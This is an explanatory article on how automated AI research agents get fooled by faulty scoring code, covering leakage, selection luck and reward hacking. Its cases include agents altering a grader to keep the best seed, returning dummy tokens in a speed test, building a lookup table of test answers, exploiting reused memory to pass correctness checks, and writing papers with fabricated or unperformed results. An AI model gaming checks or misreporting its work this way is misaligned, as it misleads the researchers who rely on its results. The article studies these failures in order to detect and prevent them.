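# How automated research agents get fooled by bugs in their own scoring code

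## How can an agent be misled by a score it computed itself?

An automated research agent is software built around a large language model that runs experiments with little human help. It proposes and makes a change to a piece of code, runs the new code, and reads a score that measures how well it performed. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from there. Many published examples are in machine learning, where experiments need a computer but no laboratory.

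Everything then depends on the score. Scoring code is all the code that turns an experiment into that number, from choosing the test data to measuring the running time. A mistake anywhere in it can produce a phantom result, a measured gain that disappears once somebody scores the same work correctly on data the agent never used. Because each experiment starts from the last success, the agent then builds on the mistake.

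### The loop

A small and much-copied example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files. The human writes program.md, a page of plain-English instructions. The agent edits train.py, which holds a small language model and the code that trains it. Neither the agent nor the human touches prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and the evaluation function. One pass through the loop goes like this:

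1. The agent reads its instructions and the results so far, and proposes a change, such as a smaller batch size.
2. It edits train.py accordingly.
3. It runs the script, which trains the model for five minutes.
4. The script prints the model's "validation bits per byte", a measure of how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Lower is better.
5. If the figure beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version, and in either case it returns to step 1.

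At five minutes a run, an agent can do about 100 experiments a night. Karpathy's own agent ran for two days. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that it tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped, and that the 20 together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. A gain that existed only in the small run's scoring would probably not have carried over to the larger model, so the speedup is decent evidence that the 20 changes were real improvements as a group, though it does not show that each one was.

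In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) ran a slower version of the same loop for ten weeks, covering roughly 100 hypotheses. A single model proposed the hypotheses, wrote the code, interpreted the results and kept the records. They point out that the keep-or-discard rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, because the search accepts any change that improves the metric and rejects any that worsens it. Their written algorithm goes from "the metric improves" to "commit the change" with no step in between.

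### What scoring code consists of

Scoring code has at least six parts, and an error in any of them can make a candidate look better than it is. Even in autoresearch, which separates the evaluator from the agent's work more cleanly than most systems do, the agent can partly influence several of these parts.

| Part | What it settles | An error that would inflate the score | Where it sits in autoresearch |
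|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Which data train the model and which test it | The same text appears on both sides | prepare.py |
| Labels | The right answers | The answers reach the model as inputs | prepare.py |
| Baseline | The score to beat | The old method ran with worse settings | The agent's record of earlier runs |
| Metric | The formula for the score | The average skips the hard cases | prepare.py, fed by the model in train.py |
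| Parsing | Which number in the output counts | The reader picks up the wrong line | train.py prints the number, the agent reads it |
| Timing | When the clock starts and stops | Work happens off the clock | prepare.py sets the limit, train.py enforces it |

The metric row needs explaining. Autoresearch is a cut-down version of Karpathy's larger project nanochat, and a documentation page on nanochat's *loss evaluation* gives the formula:

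bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes)

The evaluator does the division, but it gets the losses by calling the model, and in autoresearch the model's code is in the file that the agent rewrites. If an edit accidentally let the model see the token it has to predict at each position, the bits per byte would fall towards zero even though prepare.py hadn't changed.

Other systems give the agent a different share of the scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta research agent for machine-learning competitions and, for comparison, reproduces an older setup in which the agent chooses its own validation split, computes its own metric and reports the result. The agent in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does even more, building a whole benchmark that includes the ideal answers, the rules for partial credit and a reference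 solution. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent reads the metric from the training log and decides whether it beats the current best.

At the other extreme, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) keeps all measurement outside the code that agents can edit. Depending on the task, a protected parser reads the result or the surrounding shell times the run, so an agent cannot fake a better score or a shorter runtime by printing it. AIRA2's own design is similar. An orchestrating program fixes the splits once, hides the test labels and scores every candidate in a separate container.

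### Four causes of a false gain

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several problems that corrupt the signal a search follows: agents gaming the metrics they report, repeated use of the same validation data, bugs, brittle parsing and lucky data splits. These problems and leakage, which they found when auditing a second benchmark, can be grouped into four causes.

A coding error is an unnoticed mistake in the scoring code, such as a call to a metric function that returns a perfect loss whatever the model predicts.

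Leakage gives a model information it would not have in real use, so its score can be misleading even when the arithmetic is correct. On one language task, AIRA2's agents downloaded a public benchmark's validation data and used it as extra training data. That validation data was the test set in their version of the task.

Selection luck can mislead an agent even when its scoring code has no bugs. The same recipe trained from a different random seed gets a slightly different score, so the highest of many scores is on average too high. Quantitative finance has formulas for estimating the excess. The AI company Prime Intellect faced this problem when it set 18 models to work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which the agent must train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, requires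 a claimed record to average below 3.27859 over eight fixed seeds. With that margin, about one in a thousand claims would pass by luck alone.

The fourth cause is reward hacking, where the agent raises the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one example collected by Li and colleagues, an agent altered the grader to keep the best seed's score instead of the average. In another, an agent asked to make a language model serve requests faster returned dummy tokens during the speed test, which raised the measured rate from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, 2026) reports that people who scaled up Karpathy's loop named the pressure to improve the validation metric as its central weakness.

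Selection luck requires a different remedy from a coding error or a leak. Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds will expose selection luck, but it will not expose an error or a leak that recurs on every run. A researcher who assumes that a stable result is sound will then be more confident in the flawed score than before.

The causes can also be hard to tell apart. In the grader that keeps the best seed, an agent could have written "max" for "mean" through carelessness or because it worked out that "max" gives a higher score. The code and the score are the same in both cases. Li and colleagues therefore treat reward hacking as a question of how the agent obtained its reward, which an auditor can judge only from the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs.

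Their benchmark-building experiment shows how little can be learned from the score alone. The agent was trying to write tasks that other models fail, so a low solver score counted as success. But broken tasks, impossible requirements and faulty graders also produce low scores, and an agent that pursued only solver failure could succeed by making its tasks unsolvable. High scores were also ambiguous, because solvers can get a perfect score when the test is too easy or when an answer key is left in a file they can open. In one unsupervised run, the first three versions of the benchmark all scored 100, yet a panel of five model-based quality checks failed the first version on every criterion and the third on only two.

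Sometimes we can tell from the code whether an agent inflated its score on purpose. On a financial question-answering task, an AIRA2 agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and built a lookup table from test questions to solutions. It scored a perfect 1.0, where the best published result was 0.78. This is hard to explain as a mistake. The training on validation data is less clear. We can tell from the code that the agent downloaded the data, but not whether it realised that this was the test set, and the score would be the same either way.

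### Why a search finds rare bugs

A scoring bug that affects one experiment in a hundred is tolerable for somebody who runs a single experiment, but not for an agent that searches over many candidates. The search keeps the highest score, so it selects for candidates whose scores the bug has inflated.

Suppose each candidate has an independent chance p of containing a bug that gives it a top score. The probability that a search of n candidates contains at least one is

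P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 100 candidates, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Karpathy's 700 candidates it is 99.9%. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. With that many runs, a bug with p at only 0.01% also has about a 63% chance of turning up.

| Chance of such a bug per candidate | 40 candidates | 100 candidates | 700 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
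|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1% | 7% | 63% |

A reviewer who checked one of the 100 candidates at random would find the bug 1% of the time, compared with about 63% for a reviewer who checked the winner. Spot checks of ordinary candidates are therefore very weak evidence about the one the agent reports.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions. The 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The calculation assumes that a candidate with a bug outscores every correctly scored one, but many real bugs raise the score only a little and would win less often. It also assumes that nobody inspects the winner before the search accepts it. Finally, it assumes that each candidate has its own chance of error, which fits agents that write new scoring code for each attempt better than it fits autoresearch. With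 one fixed evaluator, a plain bug may distort all candidates' scores alike and partly cancel out when the agent compares them. More candidates then raise the chance that some edit happens to hit a weak spot in the evaluator, as with the model that sees its own answers.

The assumption that bugs occur independently is also doubtful, because one model writes all the candidates and may repeat its mistakes. If half of all searches used an agent that never makes the error, and half used one that makes it in 2% of candidates, the average rate would still be 1%, but the chance of at least one bug in 100 candidates would drop from 63% to 43%. The affected searches would tend to contain several buggy candidates each. Bugs also spread by inheritance, because once the loop accepts a buggy candidate, every later candidate starts from a copy of it.

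### Which scores get a second look

Selection would matter less if agents examined good results as hard as bad ones, but the usual instructions direct more scrutiny at bad ones. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reprints rules for an autoresearch task under which a run fails if it crashes, exceeds its time or prints no readable loss, unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug. A failed run therefore gets at least a brief search for bugs, but the rules include no similar check for a run that does surprisingly well. In the production system described in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), a failed experiment likewise prompts the agent to read the error logs, work out whether the fault is in the model or the surrounding code, and propose a repair for human review.

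This is sensible within limits, and it can rescue good work. In a competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, an AIRA2 agent added a second prediction task to its model, and the score fell. The agent checked the logs and found that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and that the loss was still decreasing, so it trained a larger model for longer. The score rose enough to earn a bronze medal, and further changes raised it to gold.

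But over a long search, most of the surviving bugs would be ones that raise the score, even if bugs were equally likely to raise or lower it. A bug that lowers the score gets noticed and fixed, or the loop discards it along with the candidate, while a bug that raises the score becomes part of the baseline.

A merely plausible score also escapes scrutiny. An autoresearch user who wrote up an overnight run for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, let an agent run 40 experiments. The agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. During the run, a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, began changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The agent compared saved versions of the code but never checked what was running. It spent about four hours proposing ideas and recording results for a configuration it had not chosen. Only the user, puzzled by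 a plateau, checked the logs. The fault lay outside the scoring code, and the scores may well have been accurate, but they were for the wrong experiment.

### When a bug buries a good idea

The same mechanism can hide a real improvement. Prime Intellect's August study reports that the model Grok 4.5 "lost row normalization twice because of its own scaling bugs". Row normalization rescales each row of a matrix to a common size, and the study counts it among the useful gains that weaker models threw away. Both times, Grok 4.5 implemented it wrongly, saw a poor score and dropped it. The study gives the case only one sentence and doesn't estimate how many training steps the idea would have saved. It does describe a wider pattern, in which weaker models took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad and abandoned whole families of methods after a single seed.

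A commentary on the study, *The Life of a Negative Result*, distinguishes four reasons for a worse score: the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, noise has hidden the gain, or the other settings do not suit the change. The score alone doesn't show which reason applies. Finding out takes extra experiments, which the better agents in the study were willing to run. When the model Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP, the first run finished at a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the standard method. The agent built a small artificial problem, found that the optimizer's steps were almost at right angles to the correct direction, and fixed the bug. The loss fell to 3.57, which was still worse than the standard method. Kimi K3 rejected SOAP, but it did so after testing something much closer to the real optimizer than the first run had.

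A false gain can also lead an agent to discard real improvements. Under a keep-or-discard rule, the inflated score becomes the score to beat. If the bug that produced it does not carry over to later candidates, candidates that are actually better will still fall short.

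## What do these bugs look like in real code?

A false score does the most damage when no later candidate can beat it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a machine-learning competition, in which two lines of an agent's own scoring code gave an unremarkable model a perfect score.

### A perfect score from mismatched labels

The competition used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. The agent had to predict each vote: model A wins, model B wins, or a tie. It measured its success by log-loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened:

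log-loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ

Here N is the number of examples and pᵢₖ is the probability the model gave to outcome k in example i. The term yᵢₖ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other two. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.099, and a model that is always certain and right scores almost exactly 0.

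The agent's data had one column per outcome, with a 1 in the column of the outcome that occurred. Its first step was to reduce the three columns to a single label per example:

```
train_labels = train_df[target_cols].idxmax(axis=1).values
```

The agent's comment in the code gives the resulting labels as 0, 1 and 2. But idxmax returns the name of the column with the largest value, not its position, so the labels were pieces of text such as "winner_model_b". The agent then called the log-loss function of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and told it which labels to expect:

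```
loss = log_loss(train_labels[val_idx], val_pred, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

None of the text labels matched 0, 1 or 2, so every yᵢₖ was 0, as if no outcome had occurred in any example. Every term in the sum was therefore 0, and the loss was 0.0 whatever the model predicted.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrate this with three examples in which the model assigned probabilities of 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.4 to a tie. The true outcomes were B, A and B. The function returned 0.0, but the correct log loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.204, which is worse than giving each outcome a probability of one third every time.

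One fix is to ask for the column's position instead of its name. Another is to delete the list of expected labels, the argument that broke the call. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, the function assumes that the prediction columns follow the alphabetical order of the labels. The three column names are already in that order, so the call would have worked without the list.

The same documentation contains a clue that the score was false. The function moves every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 before taking logarithms, so even perfect predictions should produce a tiny positive loss rather than exactly 0.0.

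The bug also depends on the library's version. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025), log_loss has raised an error since June 2025 when a true label is missing from the list of expected labels, so the agent was almost certainly running an older version. With the newer one, its code would have crashed, and agents are fairly good at repairing crashes. But the update fixed only this bug. A September 2025 release fixed another silent failure, where a tool for combining data features joined outputs of the wrong shape and produced meaningless results. An agent that writes new scoring code for every candidate calls many such functions, and any of them could have a silent failure that nobody has fixed yet.

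Log-loss cannot go below 0, so a search that relied on this figure would keep the candidate permanently. Testing on a different split of the data would not help, since the function returned 0.0 on every split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not report how they noticed the bug or what the model scored after the fix. In AIRA2, a program outside the agent's control computes the score, so the same two lines would not have affected the search.

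### A kernel that handed back the reference answer

Scoring code written by people can have the same kind of hole, and a search can then run into it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. Each task gives a piece of neural-network code written in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, and the aim is to do the same computation faster. They reported a median speedup of 1.34x over PyTorch across all the tasks. Sakana AI advertised far larger speedups on individual operations, including 381x for one normalisation operation and 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices.

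The 147x speedup should have looked odd. Lower triangular matrices have only zeros above the diagonal, and a kernel that skips all the zeros needs about a sixth of the multiplications. If PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication was running close to the hardware's maximum speed, skipping zeros could have made it at most about 6x faster.

The scoring was meant to work like this:

1. Run the PyTorch version on some inputs to get the reference answer.
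2. Run the candidate kernel on the same inputs.
3. Compare the two outputs, and reject the kernel if they differ by more than a small tolerance.
4. Time the kernels that pass, and favour the fastest.

The bug was between steps 2 and 3. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes this type of exploit, in which the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from the same memory that the reference version used. A kernel usually requests space for its output without clearing it first. If that space still holds the reference answer and the kernel does nothing else, step 3 compares the reference answer with itself. The kernel passes, and step 4 ranks it near the top because it took so little time.

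Outside users exposed the problem within days. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits the discovery to a Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels. An outsider timed one kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150x and found that it was three times slower than PyTorch. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the company's apology, in which it blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

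Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, reports that Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The company therefore knew about this kind of cheating before it published, but other cases remained in the release.

The search design probably made the problem worse. To get new proposals, the system showed its language models up to five kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A do-nothing kernel would have been the fastest, so it would have come last, as the best example to follow. The system also stored successful kernels in an archive and retrieved them as examples for related tasks, so an exploit could have spread from one task to another. Lange and colleagues released more than 17,000 kernels in a dataset they described as verified.

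Sakana AI called the behaviour reward hacking, which may be right for some of the kernels, but the same thing could have happened without the model trying to cheat. A kernel that failed to write its output because of an ordinary programming mistake could also have passed, and the search would have favoured it just as strongly.

### Right answers to flawed tasks

Even a sound correctness check would have let through some of the false speedups, because the tasks had faults. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) tested a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The system appeared to beat Kevin-32B, a model that another company had trained specifically to write kernels, by a wide margin. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when the researchers excluded the tasks they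 judged to be flawed.

One of the kernels they take apart achieved a speedup of 123.6x. Its task was to run a three-dimensional convolution, an expensive operation, and then to average the result over its channels, add a constant, apply a function called softmax, apply the function tanh and multiply by a scaling factor. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

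The averaging leaves only one number at each position, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The correct output for any input is therefore tanh(1) (about 0.762) times the scaling factor. The kernel writes that constant everywhere.

The code still contains the nested loops for the convolution and the average, but it never uses their result, and compilers routinely delete unused work. Someone skimming the file would see what looks like a complete convolution. Comparing outputs would not reveal the problem either, because the constant it returns is the right answer. The mistake was in the task, whose operations a person had arranged so that they cancelled out.

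Other tasks let a wrong answer pass. Some produced only values between −0.01 and 0.01. If the check allows errors of about 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Lange and colleagues excluded these tasks, along with those whose output hardly changed from one random input to the next or was nearly uniform along some axis. They also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to flag tasks whose PyTorch code did wasteful or redundant work.

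Their lists of flawed tasks cover almost 90 of the 200, and most are there only because of that last test. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x therefore depends heavily on what one language model classified as wasteful. It also compares two different sets of tasks, so it does not measure the true speedup on the excluded ones. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, was more lenient when it revised the benchmark, keeping tasks with redundant operations if they reflected standard real-world use or brought out edge cases worth testing. But it repaired the tasks in which a softmax followed an average and produced only ones.

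Sakana AI's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, changes the scoring in several ways:

- It tests each kernel with several input shapes and several sets of starting values, where KernelBench used a single input configuration.
- It estimates running time by more than one method and adds profiling tools that report what the hardware did.
- It draws its tasks from real workloads, such as parts of an image classifier and of a Llama language model.
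- It covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, as well as the forward pass.

Under these rules, the best forward-pass kernels were about 2.5x faster than PyTorch, and gains on the backward pass were smaller. The search had timed each kernel on only one input shape. When Lange and colleagues tried other shapes, the advantage shrank on two simple operations but held up on a larger block from an image model. A claim that the kernels for the simple operations were faster in general would therefore have been partly false.

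### Exploits and faults in the timing

KernelBench v0.1 lists four common ways in which models have obtained credit for kernels that do not deserve it:

- The model writes no CUDA code and calls an existing library function instead.
- The model writes a CUDA kernel but never calls it, and gets the answer from simpler code.
- The kernel does nothing, and the evaluation finds the reference answer in reused memory.
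- The clock measures the wrong interval.

The last of these is possible because a GPU runs independently of the CPU. When a program launches a kernel, the launch command returns immediately and the GPU computes in the background. The scoring code has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. Otherwise it measures little more than the time taken to launch the kernel. The same error occurs if the kernel runs in one stream (CUDA's term for a queue of GPU tasks) while the scoring code times another. In either case, the output can be correct even though the measured time is wrong.

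The benchmark also had a timing fault that nobody was exploiting. It made real improvements look smaller than they were. Dozens of the benchmark's tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU. On such short tasks, launching a kernel can take longer than the computation itself. Suppose launching takes 10 microseconds and computing takes 3. A kernel that computes three times as fast cuts the total from 13 to 11 microseconds, so the measured speedup is only 1.18x. The Stanford lab enlarged the tasks so that each would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One of the simplest, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

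The lab considers the list incomplete. It reports that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, and it advises people to read the code behind any very high score. It also suggests comparing a kernel's speed with the theoretical limit of the hardware.

### A baseline that did needless work

The other kernel that Lange and colleagues examine gave correct answers and did run 51.2 times faster than the PyTorch code it replaced. The problem was in the PyTorch code, which the human creators of KernelBench had written.

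The task is to multiply a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. An N-by-N diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so N numbers are enough to describe it. The PyTorch version builds the full matrix and runs a general matrix multiplication. If the second matrix has M columns, this takes N² × M multiplications, almost all of them by zero. The kernel gets the same answer with only N × M multiplications by multiplying each row of the second matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry.

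PyTorch can do that too, in one line, through a feature called broadcasting. That line would be the fair baseline, and a custom kernel would probably beat it by much less, since there is little left to optimise in multiplying each number once. Anyone who read "51x" as a measure of skill in writing GPU code would be badly misled. Recognising the shortcut still improves on the given code, and would help anyone whose own program contained the slow version. The error is crediting the whole gain to the kernel, as Lange and colleagues had done in February when they presented diagonal matrix multiplication as one of their largest speedups.

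A bug-free baseline can also mislead. The February paper compared its kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that optimises code automatically. On the 50 tasks that consist of whole neural networks, the median kernel was 1.29 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 0.92 times as fast as the compiled version. On the simplest tasks, the median speedup was larger against the compiled version (2.53x) than against ordinary PyTorch (1.13x). These figures come from the faulty evaluation and may be inflated, but they show how an agent free to choose its own baseline could report a slowdown as a speedup without any false measurement.

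### Test data under another name

Leakage can be even harder to see in the code. The AIRA2 agents that trained on their own test set did so with an ordinary command for loading a public dataset:

```
load_dataset("super_glue", "wsc")
```

The agent's task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. It was supposed to train on the examples it was given and then be tested on new ones. Instead, it downloaded the public benchmark and added the part labelled "validation" to its training data. The task's builders had used that same validation data as the test set, so the agent trained on the examples it would be tested on. Adding validation data to a final training run is common practice, so most reviewers would not be alarmed by it.

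All three runs that beat the best published result on this task had taken the step. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found it by reading through the code of every solution. They do not report what the models would have scored without the extra data, so the size of the false gain is unknown. A simple formula shows how large such a gain can be. If a fraction f of the test examples is also in the training data, and the model has memorised them, then a model with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy

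f + (1 − f) × a

With an overlap of 20%, a model that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 76% of the time, a modest improvement that many people would believe. In this case the overlap was complete, so the score could reach 100% however poor the model was. Hiding the test labels from the agents didn't help, because they could download a public copy.

Sometimes the test data overlaps with the training data of a model that the agent downloads, and the only trace in the code is the model's name. For a reading-comprehension task based on the dataset SQuAD, an agent chose a model already trained on SQuAD 2.0, a larger dataset that includes the one used for the test. For a programming task, all the runs used a model whose training data probably included the test problems or similar ones, but an auditor couldn't confirm this from the agent's code alone.

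Similar doubts surround a better-known paper by another Sakana AI system, The AI Scientist-v2, which generates whole machine-learning papers. The paper scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading conference. According to *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the system's creators inspected the paper and found that some examples may have influenced both the development of the method and its evaluation. They also found that the paper misinterpreted figures and that its code included a statistical technique it never used. The overlap is unconfirmed, but the reviewers' scores did not rule it out.

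Meiklejohn, a software researcher, had a clearer failure with his own agent. He asked it to study improvisation in recordings of the band Goose, and it built a detector for passages where the band leaves a song's composed structure. The project had grown from one question to several without holding back any recordings for a final test. Meiklejohn described the detector on a web page and showed the page to two friends. Then an audit tested the detector on 44 recordings not used in its development. The detector failed because it mistook changes within composed songs for improvisation.

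For a second attempt, Meiklejohn permanently divided the recordings into three groups for training, choosing between methods and final testing. He also wrote a method that warned against dividing the music at fixed 90-second intervals. The agent's first implementation did so anyway, and nothing in the loop reported the contradiction. Meiklejohn discarded that work too. Holding back a test set had fixed one fault, but it could not ensure that the code followed the method.

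A related project, which identifies songs during live concerts, tested its system on a concert that took place after the system was built, so no recording of that concert could have leaked into development. The system named the right song at least once during 10 of 12 performances. This is a generous way to count, because the system also switched guesses at the wrong moments.

### Where each error sat

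| Location | Case | Who wrote the faulty part | Apparent result | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Text labels passed to log-loss | The agent | Loss of 0.0 | About 1.204 in the three-example demonstration |
| Metric | Output read from reused memory | People | A correct and very fast kernel | The kernel computed nothing |
| Data | Task whose answer is a constant | People | 123.6x speedup | The kernel skipped the convolution |
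| Data | Training on the test set | The agent | Better than the best published score | Unknown |
| Baseline | Diagonal matrix multiplied in full | People | 51.2x speedup | PyTorch could use the same shortcut |
| Timing | Tasks too short to time | People | Speedups too close to 1x | Clear only after the tasks were enlarged |

People wrote the faulty part in four of the six cases, so taking the scoring code away from the agent would not have been enough to prevent them. Some of the bugs produced results that would look suspicious, at least to a person, such as a loss of exactly zero or a speedup of 123.6x. But the score of the model trained on its test set looked like ordinary progress, and only reading the code revealed the problem.

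## How often do agents report gains that are not real?

Nobody seems to have measured how often a bug in an agent's own scoring code produces a false gain. Several groups have counted broader kinds of failure, and found them in anywhere from 5% of one agent's papers to all of the papers by some other agents. The rates differ largely because the groups counted different things. A paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320 fails some of these audits, though its main result may be real. An audit that only compares the paper with the logs could pass a paper whose model was trained on its own test set.

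### Records that did not survive an audit

The most direct count comes from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who ran the agent AIRA2 three times on each of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, a collection of machine-learning problems drawn from recent research. AIRA2 appeared to beat the best published result on 11 tasks. The researchers read all the code behind those 11 results and found problems in five of them.

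Three of the other five are the lookup table of test answers, the model trained on its own test set, and the programming model that had probably seen the test problems. The last two tasks used SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, and the agent started from models that other people had already trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. On one of these tasks it even kept the model's final layer, because the model's three possible answers were the ones the task asked for. Many researchers would consider starting from such a model sensible, and the result misleads only if somebody credits the agent with a better method. The share of false records is therefore 2 in 11 if only clear leakage counts, and 5 in 11 if every doubtful case does.

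The type of task made a large difference. Of the 11 records, all five for predicting molecular properties or forecasting rideshare demand were clean, but only one of the six for language or programming tasks was. The agent trained its models from scratch on the molecule and rideshare tasks, while on the others it could download models and data that overlapped with the test.

The size of a gain did not show whether it was real. The lookup table beat the best published score by 28%, and the largest clean gain was a 29% cut in the error on one molecular property.

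Hambardzumyan and colleagues audited their own system, so they had full access but also an interest in the outcome. Their audit provides little evidence about scoring bugs, because a program outside the agent's control computed the scores.

### Speedups under stricter tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) comes closer to measuring faults in the scoring itself. It retests seven models on KernelBench, the GPU benchmark that Sakana AI used, with a corrected baseline and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its code, which had seemed faster than PyTorch, was slower on average. None of the seven models averaged more than 1x at any difficulty level.

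The baseline correction concerned a number format called TF32, which lets recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. The corrected test compares each kernel with PyTorch running in TF32, since a kernel can otherwise look fast simply because PyTorch is in its slower mode. The change mainly affected problems limited by arithmetic speed, which make up 21.2% of the total. The hidden tests caught kernels that relied on peculiarities of the benchmark's usual inputs, which affected 11.6% of problems. Both figures are shares of problems, not of claimed speedups, so they do not give the fraction of gains that were false.

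Many gains can be real even when the average speedup is below 1x. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested a frontier model on 56 of KernelBench's simplest problems. It wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them, and independent checks confirmed a speedup on 22 problems, with a median of 1.235x. They also found that on 4 of 60 problems the benchmark's correctness check accepts an output of all zeros. A wrong kernel could therefore pass on those 4 problems, but a model may seldom have exploited this.

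A search can also tailor a kernel to the settings used in the test. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes 65 searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a kernel for an Apple GPU and kept the better version each time. The kernel could read its problem's parameters, so it could detect the test settings and treat them specially, although the instructions required code that worked for any setting. After each search, the experimenters ran the winner once on a setting the search had not used, and some winners gave wrong answers on it. The result of this check never went back to the model, so the search could not adapt to it.

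Other gains are real on the test but much smaller in use. In *FastKernels* (2026), which tests kernels inside production systems, speedups of up to 6.6x on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25x for the whole program. Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of this. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

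times as fast. With f at 20% and s at 6.6, that is only 1.2x, even if every measurement is correct. The more worrying result is that only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

### Papers that do not match their experiments

An agent can introduce a false claim when it writes up its own work, after the scoring is finished. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three commercial agents write 39 computer-science papers each, 117 in total, in an experiment called ResearchArena. For each paper, two of the researchers compared the text with the code and logs. They recorded a mismatch if a reported number disagreed with the result files, or if the paper described settings or components that differed from the code.

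Zhang and colleagues applied the label "fabricated results" to 5% of papers from Codex running GPT-5.4, 31% from Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and 77% from Kimi Code running K2.5. Overall, that is about 44 papers, or 38%. The label seems too harsh when a setting merely differs from the configuration file, but it fits some cases, such as when Kimi Code reported baselines that it had never run.

A paper can match its logs and still report a gain that isn't real, because a gain measured on one random seed may come entirely from selecting a lucky result. Zhang and colleagues judged that 41% of Codex's papers rested on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one random seed.

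*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher failure rate. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times against a list of integrity criteria and failed 114 of them (84%).

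The strict pass rule explains only a little of the result. A paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 criteria, so a paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would fail 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). But 104 papers would still have failed under a looser rule that required 90% of the criteria, which usually allows one miss.

The choice of judge mattered more. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12 papers, compared with the original judge's 6, reversing 7 of the 24 failures and 1 of the 6 passes. If those proportions held for all 135 papers, the failure rate would drop from 84% to about 62%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the regrading does not show which judge was right.

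Lee and colleagues also sorted the failures into overlapping types:

- In 90 papers, the text and the code did not match.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.
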